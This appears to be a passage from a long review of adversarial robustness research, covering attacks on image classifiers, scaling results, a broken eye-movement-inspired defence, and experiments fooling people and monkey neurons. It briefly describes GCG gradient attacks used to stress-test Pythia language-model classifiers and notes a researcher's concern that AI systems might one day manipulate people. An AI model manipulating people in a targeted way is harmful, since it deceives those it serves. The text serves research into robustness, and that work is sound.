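Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial inputs contain no such information. He changed the attack so that it had to fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still gave the right answer. With a budget of 8/255, it fooled its target 98.6% of the time, about as often as the standard attack. But only 0.8% of these inputs drew the same wrong answer from a newly trained network, against 52.1% for the standard attack. He then repeated the mislabelling experiment. Networks trained on standard attacks scored 23.7% on correctly labelled test pictures. Networks trained on his attacks scored 2.5%, because they had learned the wrong labels, which they gave to 75.9% of the test pictures.

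Nakkiran also built a problem with no faint useful features. The pictures are all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it had memorised almost all of them, including the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on nearly every test picture. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust.

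Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that some adversarial inputs are bugs, but argued that fixing the bugs will not be enough because useful non-robust features also exist. They pointed out that the black-and-white problem makes networks vulnerable only when there are wrong labels and overfitting. The two sides ended up with similar views, but it remains open how much of a given network's weakness comes from bugs and how much from non-robust features. Nakkiran thought that the answer depends on how the attacker searches.

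Zieba and Bongard expected learners that handle objects to overfit less. If overfitting caused most adversarial inputs, handling objects might be enough to help, even without adversarial training. Adversarial inputs that exploit useful features are a harder case, because a faint pattern that helps a classifier name a frog also helps a robot recognise one. Training on the robot's experience would favour the pattern too, unless the robot's movement disrupts it. Some patterns probably would not survive a change of viewpoint, but a fine texture that covers the whole animal might.

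### Image robustness in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models on the leaderboard with undefended ones. The table gives the most robust model on each of three benchmarks. CIFAR-100 has small pictures like CIFAR-10 but 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

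| Benchmark | Budget per pixel | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024, so these records had stood for about two years. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had still risen well above Mądry and colleagues' 46%. The gap in clean accuracy in the table is larger than the loss from adversarial training itself, because the best undefended models often have a better design or more data. When Bunzel compared defended and undefended models of exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The loss has shrunk, at least on ImageNet, where the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for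 those published in 2024.

People may not score 100% on attacked images, which makes a network's score of 75% harder to judge. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 attacked images that their own best CIFAR-10 model, with 73.71% robust accuracy, got wrong. Assuming these people would have got all the other images right, their average score was 90.46%. Some of the attacks had changed what the picture showed, and the researchers judged 727 of the images invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.49% and people average 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

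That gap is a rough estimate. All three people belonged to the research team, and the calculation counts them as correct on 7,371 images they never saw. The attacks were also aimed at the network, and nobody searched for images that would fool these three people, so the comparison favours them.

### How far scale goes

Bartoldson and colleagues' main purpose was to find out whether more computing would close the gap. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images, which image generators of varying quality had produced. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked images. For perfect artificial images it reduces to

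L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E does not shrink, and it corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, close to their estimate for people.

The formula was useful at ordinary scales because it indicated that earlier record-holders had been too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, by one point for the same training compute. The researchers' largest run, which set the 73.71% record, used 300 million distinct artificial images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. By their rule of thumb, training the language model Llama-7b took about 4 × 10^22 operations, so training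 the classifier, which sorts thumbnail pictures into ten categories, took at least a fortieth as much.

They estimated that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. This extrapolates almost a billionfold beyond anything they ran, so the exact figure means little. But the gains from scale were clearly diminishing, and they concluded that progress needs better algorithms and network designs. This is compatible with the training view, since better algorithms are still a matter of training, but it counts against the hope that larger models will become robust through scale alone.

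Results for language models are somewhat better. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports experiments with Pythia, a family of language models in many sizes, trained as classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. The researchers trained the classifiers against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for text that makes the model err. The computing needed to push the attack success rate down to 10% and keep it there grew more slowly than the models did. On the spam task the exponent was 0.60, so a tenfold increase in scale required about four times as much computing for defence. On two other tasks the exponents were 0.40 and 0.35, although the wider interval for the 0.35 estimate included zero.

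Larger models needed relatively less compute for the defence, but they still needed it. The classifiers were far simpler than a chatbot and gave a label without reasoning first, so the results don't show whether longer reasoning helps. Longer reasoning is more like taking a second look than like training, because it gives the model more time with the input and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Outside the budget

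Adversarial training protects against the kinds of attack it trains on. In the Pythia experiments, when the researchers trained on a weaker attack that used random text, no model of any size reached the 10% target. For images, the training objective covers only small changes to pictures from the training distribution, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such changes are a very small part of what a model ought to withstand. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes proposals for defences that keep adapting as new kinds of attack appear. It also reports that when AutoAttack came out, its makers retested more than 50 defended models and found that many papers had overstated robustness by over ten points, so even protection against changes within the budget has often been weaker than it looked.

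Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust ImageNet classifiers well outside the budget for pixel changes. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust classifiers would confidently place in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". The search makes this an adversarial test, but the pictures were new, with no limit on pixel changes. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with them about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

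The 50% figure is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because the experiment's design guaranteed it. The two classifiers in each comparison always gave opposite answers to a question with two options, so one of them always agreed with the person, and the average over all four classifiers had to be 50%. The experiment did show that none of the four agreed with people much more often than the others. In the researchers' simulations, a classifier that drew its categories where people do agreed with them more than 85% of the time. A better measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree with people more.

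Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why adversarial training leaves so much uncovered. They adjusted many samples of random noise until a network classified each one with high confidence as, for example, a cat. Then they measured how many independent directions the resulting images spread out in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images spread in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, against about 10 for real photographs of one category. If the network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture lies close to it, and a small change is enough to move the picture inside. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, but even the best still spread over about 250 directions. Most images from those regions looked like noise, though a recognisable horse or dog appeared in a few categories of the most robust networks.

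The comparison with photographs exaggerates the difference, because people would also accept as cats many pictures that no camera would produce, such as a cat under heavy static. The human region must therefore extend in more than 10 directions. The trend across networks doesn't depend on that comparison, and it suggests that adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception, but not by much.

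### What the view predicts

If robustness comes from training, then a disembodied learner with suitable data should do as well as an embodied one. The fairest test compares a robot's network with a second network of the same design, trained for the same number of steps on the robot's recordings, including its movements. Both networks are then tested with adaptive attacks that have the same budget. Without adversarial training, both should have a robust accuracy near zero at a perturbation size of 8/255, however many objects the robot has handled. With adversarial training, both should improve by about the same amount. A result that would count against this view is the robot's network keeping, for example, 30% accuracy without adversarial training while the second network keeps none.

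Researchers need to define "suitable data" before anyone sees the results, for the same reason they need to define Bongard's "right kind" of body. Otherwise, whenever the embodied learner wins, a defender of the training view can say that the twin's data were unsuitable. Training the twin on the robot's recordings prevents that objection, but a tie would then show only that the body is unnecessary once the data exist. The body might still be the most efficient way to collect them.

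The robot's one remaining advantage over its twin is that it can choose its next experience based on its mistakes. Adversarial training does something similar without a body, by searching at every step for the inputs that the current weights handle worst. It targets small pixel changes, and the training view has the stronger argument for attacks of that kind. But for strange poses and unfamiliar objects, a robot's own choices may well be the better guide to what it still has to learn.

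If the robot can also move before it answers, a fair comparison must give the other system the same extra views. Developers can combine the two approaches, as they do when they retrain robot models on attacks, train a moving defence against patches, or build eye-like movements into a classifier.

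## How easily humans and animals are fooled

The argument for bodies assumes that people and animals resist adversarial inputs. According to *Can you hear me now?* (2020), errors on such inputs imply the most striking reported gap between human and machine perception. But until 2018 nobody had tested people thoroughly, because nobody can read gradients from a brain. Since then, researchers have searched for attacks on neural networks and shown the altered pictures to people or monkeys. These are still adversarial tests, although the search uses a substitute for the brain.

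### A glimpse and a long look

An image altered to fool several networks at once often fools other networks too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such images also fool people. They gave each of ten image classifiers an added layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, then altered images to fool all ten together. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit and enough for people to notice. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of black-and-white noise, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

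Any pattern laid over a picture makes it harder to read, so as a control the researchers turned the same pattern upside down before adding it. This kept the pattern's strength but broke its alignment with the picture. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, a follow-up by much the same team, put the increase at between 4 and 9 percentage points. In another condition, neither answer on offer was correct. For example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". They chose the attacker's category more often than chance, which is hard to explain by loss of picture quality alone.

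People who could look for as long as they liked were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggested two reasons. The visual cortex has many more feedback connections than feedforward ones, while the networks had no feedback, and feedback needs time to work. Or people may remain vulnerable during long looks, but to attacks that networks without feedback cannot help find. A third possibility is that the advantage of a long look might come partly from eye movement, a modest use of the body, because 63 milliseconds is too short for a person to move her eyes to another part of the picture.

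Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller, between 2/255 and 16/255. In each of three experiments, almost 400 people saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the copy that looked more like, say, a cat. In the most careful version, the attack pushed one copy of a photograph of something else, such as an omelette, towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked about cats in some blocks of trials and about trucks in others. Their choices changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the less damaged copy.

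With a perturbation of 2/255, people agreed with the attack on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the images agreed with it on 85.3%, so its agreement was about 18 times as far above chance as people's.

Even that ratio understates the difference, because a forced choice can reveal a leaning too weak to change what anyone sees. Nobody in these experiments thought an omelette was a cat. When participants had to name what a single picture showed, they made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. Networks often choose the wrong category with high confidence. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, still sees the small human effect as a warning that AI systems might one day manipulate people in a targeted way.

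Guessing that a machine will label a patch of static a robin is different from mistaking the static for a robin. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the label a network will give, even for pictures that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and dropped to near chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answers.

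The small effect counts against one form of the argument for bodies, since physical experience with things such as cats evidently does not remove people's sensitivity to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks share this sensitivity. If so, people may pick up some of the faint but predictive features that Ilyas and colleagues found in networks, though people give them far less weight than networks do.

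### Attacking neurons in a monkey

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, measured brain activity rather than behaviour. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They had no gradients for these sites, so they built a model to supply them and improved it over six days.

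The researchers began with an adversarially trained network and added a layer that predicted how strongly each recording site would fire. They used the model's gradients to alter photographs, raising or lowering the predicted firing of one site as far as they could within a set limit on the size of the changes. The monkey then looked at the original and altered photographs for a tenth of a second each while electrodes counted the neural spikes. Overnight the researchers retrained the model on the monkey's responses, and the next day they used the improved version to alter new photographs. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold.

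Their budget limited the total change to a picture, not the change to each pixel. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value. For pictures of the size they used, changing every value by 8/255 gives a total of about 12. Their smallest budget was 1, which is less than the change from turning a single pixel from black to white. When people had to say whether two pictures differed by that much, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

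To compare neurons with artificial units, the researchers divided each change in response by how much that site's or unit's response normally varied between photographs. Units near the output of an ordinary network shifted by more than ten times their normal variation. The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as those units, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The monkey's neurons may be more fragile than these measurements show, because the researchers could attack the networks directly but could attack the neurons only through an imperfect model of them.

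The changes were large enough to reverse what a site seemed to respond to. At a budget of between 2.5 and 4, an altered photograph from the category that normally drew a site's weakest response drew as strong a response as the category that normally drew its strongest. At a budget of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the categories that normally drew the strongest response.

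Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, 2025) used the same general approach in three monkeys to steer groups of about ten neural sites at once. They could raise the activity of one site while leaving its neighbours almost unchanged, or push the whole group towards a chosen pattern.

One of their tests imitated eye movement. The researchers cropped eight views from each of twelve snapshots, altered each view separately, and showed them in sequence for about 180 milliseconds each, roughly as long as an eye rests on one spot. Averaged over the views, the monkeys' responses still reproduced the target pattern, a logo spelling "MIT". The model had predicted that a single fixed alteration, added to every image, would have no effect on average. Eye movement therefore probably helps against a fixed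 pattern, but not against an attacker who can recompute the pattern for each view. The monkeys kept their gaze still while the screen changed, so this attacker knew what each view would be. Someone attacking a freely moving animal would have to predict where it would look next.

### How fragile neurons can support reliable sight

If a barely visible change to an image can make a monkey's neurons respond as if it belonged to another category, why do monkeys and people see so reliably? Guo and colleagues offered two explanations. Monkeys and people may be easier to fool than they seem, in which case a better attack would show it. Or the brain may correct the errors of single neurons by combining the responses of many.

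*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested the first explanation on 119 people. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose among nine animal categories. With a total budget of 30, attacks generated using an ordinary network had hardly any effect, while attacks generated using an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of the answers. When the latter attacks targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for longer, up to eight tenths of a second, made little difference.

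A change of 30 is large, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20/255. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. Guo and colleagues had pointed out that, when changes larger than 20 are allowed, an attacker can fool people without any model by pasting a target object into the picture. If the attack has in effect drawn a dog, a person who answers "dog" has not made a mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded such pictures as invalid when they compared people with networks.

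The category changes depended on finding the right alteration, because blending in photographs of the target category had no effect when the alterations were limited to the same size. But this does not show that the new answers were wrong. Elsayed and colleagues had used the judgement of people with unlimited time to decide what a picture really showed. That standard cannot be used when the aim is to fool such people, and there is no agreed replacement. The 2023 result therefore shows that people's answers are less stable than most researchers had assumed, but not that people are as easy to fool as machines.

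Gaziv and colleagues also showed the attacked images to a second adversarially trained network of the same design as the one they had attacked. The images had to be changed about twice as much for people to make errors at the same rate as this network. This may overstate people's advantage, because attacks usually transfer more easily between networks of the same design than from a network to a person. Adversarial training had closed most of the large gap between people and ordinary networks without giving the network a body.

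The second explanation is error correction. Suppose that a monkey tells dogs from cats by averaging 100 neurons. Each neuron fires one unit more strongly for dogs, and the dividing line is halfway, so an attacker who wants a cat to look like a dog must raise the average by half a unit. The attacker can change the image only by a limited amount. Using all of that change on one neuron raises it by two units, which reverses its answer but raises the average by only 0.02. Pushing all 100 neurons together works better, but if each responds to a different, unrelated pattern of pixels, the attacker must divide the change among 100 patterns. Each neuron then rises by 2/√100, or 0.2 units, and so does the average. This is less than the half unit needed, so the monkey still sees a cat, even though the attacker could have reversed any one of its neurons.

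The protection disappears if the neurons share a weakness, because a single pattern then raises all of them by two units. That may be why pooling does not protect an ordinary network, which also combines many artificial neurons to produce an output. The steering experiments suggest that a group of ten sites is not enough to stop a coordinated attack, but they provide little evidence about the far larger number of neurons that an animal presumably uses to decide.

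### What might do the protecting

Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences that might explain why people are harder to fool than networks:

- People learn from richer experience.
- They use vision for many purposes besides naming things.
- They represent a scene as solid objects in three dimensions.
- Their visual cortex has feedback.

Of the four, the first is the closest to having a body during training. Yet the researchers cite evidence for all four from networks, which became more robust to attack with larger training sets, several tasks at once, information about depth or objects, or feedback. The evidence on training data is mixed, since Hesse and colleagues found that larger datasets made Transformers less robust.

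The eye might also protect people, because it sees sharply only at the centre of gaze and could blur away patterns that a network would pick up. If blur were the main protection, attacks designed to survive it should affect people much more than other attacks do. Elsayed and colleagues suspected this, but Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliable sign of a strong increase.

Reddy, Pant and colleagues built the eye's uneven sampling into the classifier itself in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (NeurIPS 2020). One version resampled each picture to be sharp around a chosen point and coarser further out. The other took four crops of increasing size around the point and shrank them all to the size of the smallest, imitating the range of scales in the visual cortex. Both versions used five fixed points, one in the middle and four towards the corners, and averaged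 the scores.

Against attacks with budgets up to about 5/255, these networks beat the best comparison network by up to about 30%, though in some tests they did no better. The advantage vanished at larger budgets. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, the accuracy of every network without adversarial training had fallen to about zero by 13/255, and an adversarially trained network did better than either design. On normal ImageNet pictures, the sharp-centred version was 1.62 points more accurate than the best comparison network. Most of the attacks took only five steps. The researchers sent gradients through the resampling and found similar gains with twenty steps, but later attacks on another defence needed hundreds, so the gains may be smaller than they appear.

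Noise may also make animals harder to fool. Biological neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same input. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that similar randomness makes networks less vulnerable to attack, in hearing as well as in vision. The noise makes a network's responses to a clean input overlap with its responses to the attacked version, so the attack shifts them less clearly. It also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. This protection, which animals have and ordinary networks lack, does not depend on having a body.

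### A defence that copied eye movements

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took the idea of a moving eye further. They pointed out that people's eyes keep making tiny jumps, called microsaccades, and larger ones from place to place, so the brain classifies a stream of slightly different images rather than a single frame. They suspected that this makes sight more robust, and they imitated it without any moving parts.

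Their system copies each picture at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4. It adds noise to every copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. A network then classifies all the copies together. An attack that fools a network's final answer often leaves its earlier layers favouring the right category, so the system also collects predictions from many layers. It combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which stops any one layer from deciding the result.

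Without adversarial training, they reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8/255 and the standard AutoAttack test. That was close to the best models on CIFAR-10 and better than the best on CIFAR-100. When they searched for changes to an image that would make the network assign it to a given category, the results looked like that category to people. Many robust networks have this property, so it seemed good evidence that the defence worked.

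The defense was not robust. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system with the developers' code and attacked it with methods that other researchers had already published. The table gives its accuracy on 100 test images as they strengthened the attack.

| Attack (budget 8/255) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
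|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the original test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, searching on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The random shifts and noise changed the gradient on every pass, so the gradient from a single pass was mostly noise. Averaging over many passes recovered the direction. CrossMax also hid the gradient, but when the researchers replaced it with a plain average, they found attacks that also worked against the full system. Their first report overstated the damage because a bug let the attack make changes ten times larger than the budget allowed. Fort found the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

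The researchers could not test the strongest versions of the defence, which used larger models, longer training or adversarial training, because the developers had not released them. The version they tested gives a little protection, since an ordinary network's accuracy under attack would be near 0%, but it falls far below the 75.28% of the best adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that arguments from the human visual system are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

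Real eye movements may still be useful. The system made all its copies by randomly shifting one picture that the attacker had already altered. A person looks again at whatever seems odd, and what she sees from a new position depends on the scene itself. Moving a camera through a scene tests that ability more fairly than jittering a photograph.

### Why species comparisons cannot isolate the body

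People are harder to fool than ordinary networks, so the second premise of the argument holds in its weaker form. But years of varied experience, feedback, noisy neurons and eyes that see sharply only in the middle of their view might explain this as well as a body could. Engineers can build most of these features into a machine that never moves, and a robot that runs on an ordinary network has few of them.

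People also face weaker attacks than networks do, so these experiments give only an upper limit on human robustness, and that limit has fallen as models of human vision have improved. With the same limit on how much an image could change, a better guide network raised the attack's effect on human answers from almost nothing to 90%. A few days of extra recordings nearly tripled the effect of the smallest changes on the monkey's neurons. Nobody knows how far human robustness would fall if an attacker had gradients for a whole brain.

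## Learning by acting compared with learning by watching

The argument for bodies and the training view lead to different predictions about two machines that differ only in whether they act. Four experiments come close to this comparison, though the learners usually differed in more than whether they acted. The experiments mostly tested unfamiliar conditions, such as new positions, viewpoints or combinations of colour and shape, and none used adversarial inputs.

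### A robot that learned by touch before sight

Zieba and Bongard simulated a robot that had to judge whether the cylinder in front of it was large or small. The large cylinder's radius was 1.5 times the small one's. The robot had a fixed trunk and two arms, each with a shoulder and an elbow joint. A neural network with 75 adjustable weights read four sensors, moved the four joints and gave its answer as a number, ideally 0.5 for a large cylinder and −0.5 for a small one. A program searched for good weights by testing 16 sets at a time and shifting each new batch towards the sets with the smallest errors.

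The researchers varied what the four sensors measured. Some robots had only proprioception, the sense of where one's own joints are. Others had only distance readings, which stood in for vision. The rest started with proprioception, ended with vision and were tested with vision alone. One training schedule made this switch abruptly at the halfway point. The other three used only proprioception for the first 30% of training, phased in vision over the next 60%, and used only vision for the last 10%.

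A robot that senses only its joints learns nothing about a cylinder until it touches it, so it has to move. Successful robots typically closed both arms and pulled the cylinder against the trunk, so its starting position no longer mattered, much as with the robot that pulled tins to a fixed distance. Zieba and Bongard hoped that robots would keep doing this once they could see.

Each robot trained on only four, six or eight cases. The horizontal layout put the cylinders in a row from left to right, and the vertical layout put them at different distances from the trunk. In these two layouts, both sizes appeared at every position. In the alternating layout, large and small cylinders alternated across a grid, so each position had only one size. The test used both sizes at 78 positions across the area the arms could reach. The error is the average gap between the robot's answer and the right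 one near the end of a trial, so a robot that always answers "large" has an error of 0.5.

The table gives the average test errors. The last row comes from Zieba's thesis, which added a layout with 16 positions spread evenly over the whole area.

| Training layout | Cases | Vision only | Proprioception only | Proprioception, then vision (four schedules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 4 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.34–0.36 |
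| Vertical | 6 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.30–0.35 |
| Vertical | 8 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.25–0.32 |
| Horizontal | 4 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.24–0.28 |
| Horizontal | 6 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21–0.26 |
| Horizontal | 8 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.21–0.24 |
| Alternating | 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.34–0.39 |
| Alternating | 6 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Alternating | 8 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19–0.23 |
| Spread over the whole area | 32 | 0.057 | 0.028 | 0.073–0.094 |

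With six cases in the vertical layout, the vision-only robots were only a little better than guessing. They had learned the positions they trained on and mostly failed elsewhere. The robots trained on any of the four staged schedules did significantly better, although an error of 0.30 is still poor. They also moved the cylinders much more than the vision-only robots did.

The gain was clearest when training was sparse. With eight cases in the vertical or horizontal layout, no staged schedule was significantly better than vision alone. With four cases in the alternating layout, nothing helped, because a robot could work out the size from the position, and even the robots that used touch memorised the positions. With six cases in the horizontal layout, one staged schedule did worse than vision alone (0.26 against 0.22), but the difference was no longer statistically significant in Zieba's thesis,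 which used twice as many runs. The evidence for a reversal with 32 cases is stronger, since three of the four schedules were significantly worse than vision alone.

The last row fits the training view well. Spreading the training positions over the whole area cut the vision-only error to 0.057, far below any error reached by starting with touch and using fewer positions. The whole-area runs also used at least four times as many simulated trials. Starting with touch seems to have made up for a lack of varied data, but it made the results worse once the data were varied.

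The vision-only robots had arms too, so the experiment did not compare a learner that acts with one that only watches. Zieba examined some of the best vision-only robots from the horizontal layout with six cases and found that they also moved the cylinders before answering, in some runs to a central spot. What the robot did with the cylinder mattered more than which sense it had started with, and touch was one way to get it to handle the cylinder usefully. The staged robots could still grip the cylinder during the test, so at least part of their advantage came from using their bodies at that point. Zieba and Bongard did not test them with their arms held still, which would have shown whether their vision had improved as well. The robot's form never changed, so the result is not evidence about the growing bodies in Bongard's keynote.

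The robot's "vision" was also very simple. Each of its four eyes sent out a fan of nine rays and averaged the distances into one number. With only four inputs, the worst pattern of small changes moves a linear score twice as far as a typical random pattern, compared with 55 times as far for the 3,072 values in a small colour picture. So these robots had little of the weakness that makes image classifiers easy to attack, regardless of how they had learned.

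The paper reports 2,250 runs, but three layouts, three numbers of cases, six kinds of sensor training and 50 runs of each combination make 2,700. Five kinds of sensor training would give 2,250. The thesis has 100 runs of each combination and gives the correct total of 5,400. Its results show much the same pattern, so the error probably doesn't affect the conclusions.

### An agent that moves and a classifier that sees one picture

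A DeepMind study, *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019), did include a learner that could not act. One learner was a simulated agent in a room with two objects, which received an instruction such as "find a red ball". It trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn rewards, and it earned a reward by bumping into the correct object. The other learner, a classifier, received the same instructions with only the first frame of the agent's view, and had to answer "left" or "right". The two networks had the same design apart from the final layer.

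The training instructions covered ten colours and ten shapes but left out red and green hats and red and green ice lollies. Both learners had seen each of these colours and shapes separately. When asked for the missing combinations, the agent chose the right object every time and the classifier did so 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The difference is large, and it held across repeated training runs. But besides being able to act, the agent saw many frames of every scene from changing distances, in both training and testing, while the classifier had one distant view. Hill and colleagues suggest that the distance may explain why the classifier got only 95% right even on its training instructions. They also describe the agent's richer experience as "an implicit form of data augmentation", meaning that it worked like the common practice of training on many altered copies of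 each picture. A classifier trained on the agent's recorded frames might have caught up, but they didn't train one.

In another experiment by Hill and colleagues, two agents that both learned by acting generalised differently. One moved around a 9-by-9 grid that it saw from above, and the other moved through a three-dimensional room. Both learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. When asked to put the other seven on the bed, the grid agent succeeded 40% of the time and the room agent 63%. Hill and colleagues then kept the grid agent's view centred on the agent, and its score rose to 60%. Enlarging that view to show the whole room gave 64%, so the gain came from the centred view and not from having to remember what was out of sight.

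Animals get a view centred on themselves from having a body, which an advocate of embodiment could cite as an advantage, but a disembodied learner could get the same kind of view by training on recordings from a camera on someone's head. The variety of the training data also mattered, even among agents that could all act. The researchers taught agents to follow instructions such as "find something that is not a box" and then tested them on new objects. Agents trained on 6 objects succeeded 40% of the time, which was worse than guessing. Those trained on 40 objects succeeded 60% of the time, and those trained on 100 succeeded 78% of the time.

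### Learning from pictures that an agent collected

Giving both learners similar pictures removes part of this problem. Clay, König and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Concept Mapping*, trained three networks with the same design up to an inner layer of 256 units. One network controlled an agent in Obstacle Tower, a simulated maze of rooms, doors and keys. The agent's reward came from a second network, not from progress in the game. The second network predicted what the agent would see after each action, and the agent received more reward when the prediction was wrong. This artificial curiosity drove it through doors and into new rooms.

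The other two networks never acted. They received, in random order, pictures that a trained agent had collected in the maze. One, an autoencoder, learned to compress each picture into the 256 units and rebuild it from them. The other learned from millions of labelled examples to name the objects in each picture.

Clay and colleagues then asked how easily they could read off from the 256 units whether a picture showed, say, a door to the next level:

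1. They showed the network five pictures of such a door and noted which pairs of units were active together.
2. They kept the ten pairs that occurred most consistently.
3. They counted a new picture as showing the door if enough of those pairs were active.

Guessing would be right half the time. The agent's network did better than the autoencoder on all six kinds of object, and on average about as well as the network trained on labels. It did worst on keys and the doors they open, which the agent had not yet learned to use.

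The result shows that a learner can acquire useful categories by exploring, without labels. It is weaker evidence that acting was the reason. An autoencoder has to reproduce the whole picture, including the walls and the lighting, whereas an agent can ignore whatever doesn't help it choose an action. A closer comparison would have been a network that watched the recordings, received a list of the actions and learned to predict the next frame. The method of identifying objects from the networks' activity may also have favoured the agent. On average only 8 of its 256 units were active in a picture, so a few pairs could stand out, while the other two networks spread their activity more widely. Clay and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing each unit's activity with its own average.

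The test pictures came from the same maze as the training pictures, so the experiment tested learning from few labels, not robustness, even to unfamiliar conditions. The paper opens with adversarial attacks and proposes that networks that learn more as people do will make errors more like people's, but it does not compare the two sets of errors.

### Machines raised like newborn chicks

Acting doesn't guarantee good generalisation either. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared newborn chicks with simulated agents that grew up in a copy of the chicks' surroundings. The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week alone in a chamber where a screen showed a single object rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first thing they see and want to be near it, which is known as imprinting.

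In the test, one wall showed the familiar object from one of 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new. The other wall showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour, from the viewpoints at which the chick had seen its own object. On most trials, the unfamiliar object's pixels therefore matched what the chick remembered more closely, and a chick that went by the raw image would choose the wrong wall.

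Pak and colleagues trained 312 agents in a video-game version of the chamber. Each agent had a camera, could walk and turn, and was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded novelty instead of food or points. After a million steps, the researchers froze the agents' weights and gave them the same test.

| | Chicks | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent near the familiar object when the other wall was blank | 88% | 59% |
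| Share that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Share that recognised the object from new viewpoints | 87% | 5% |

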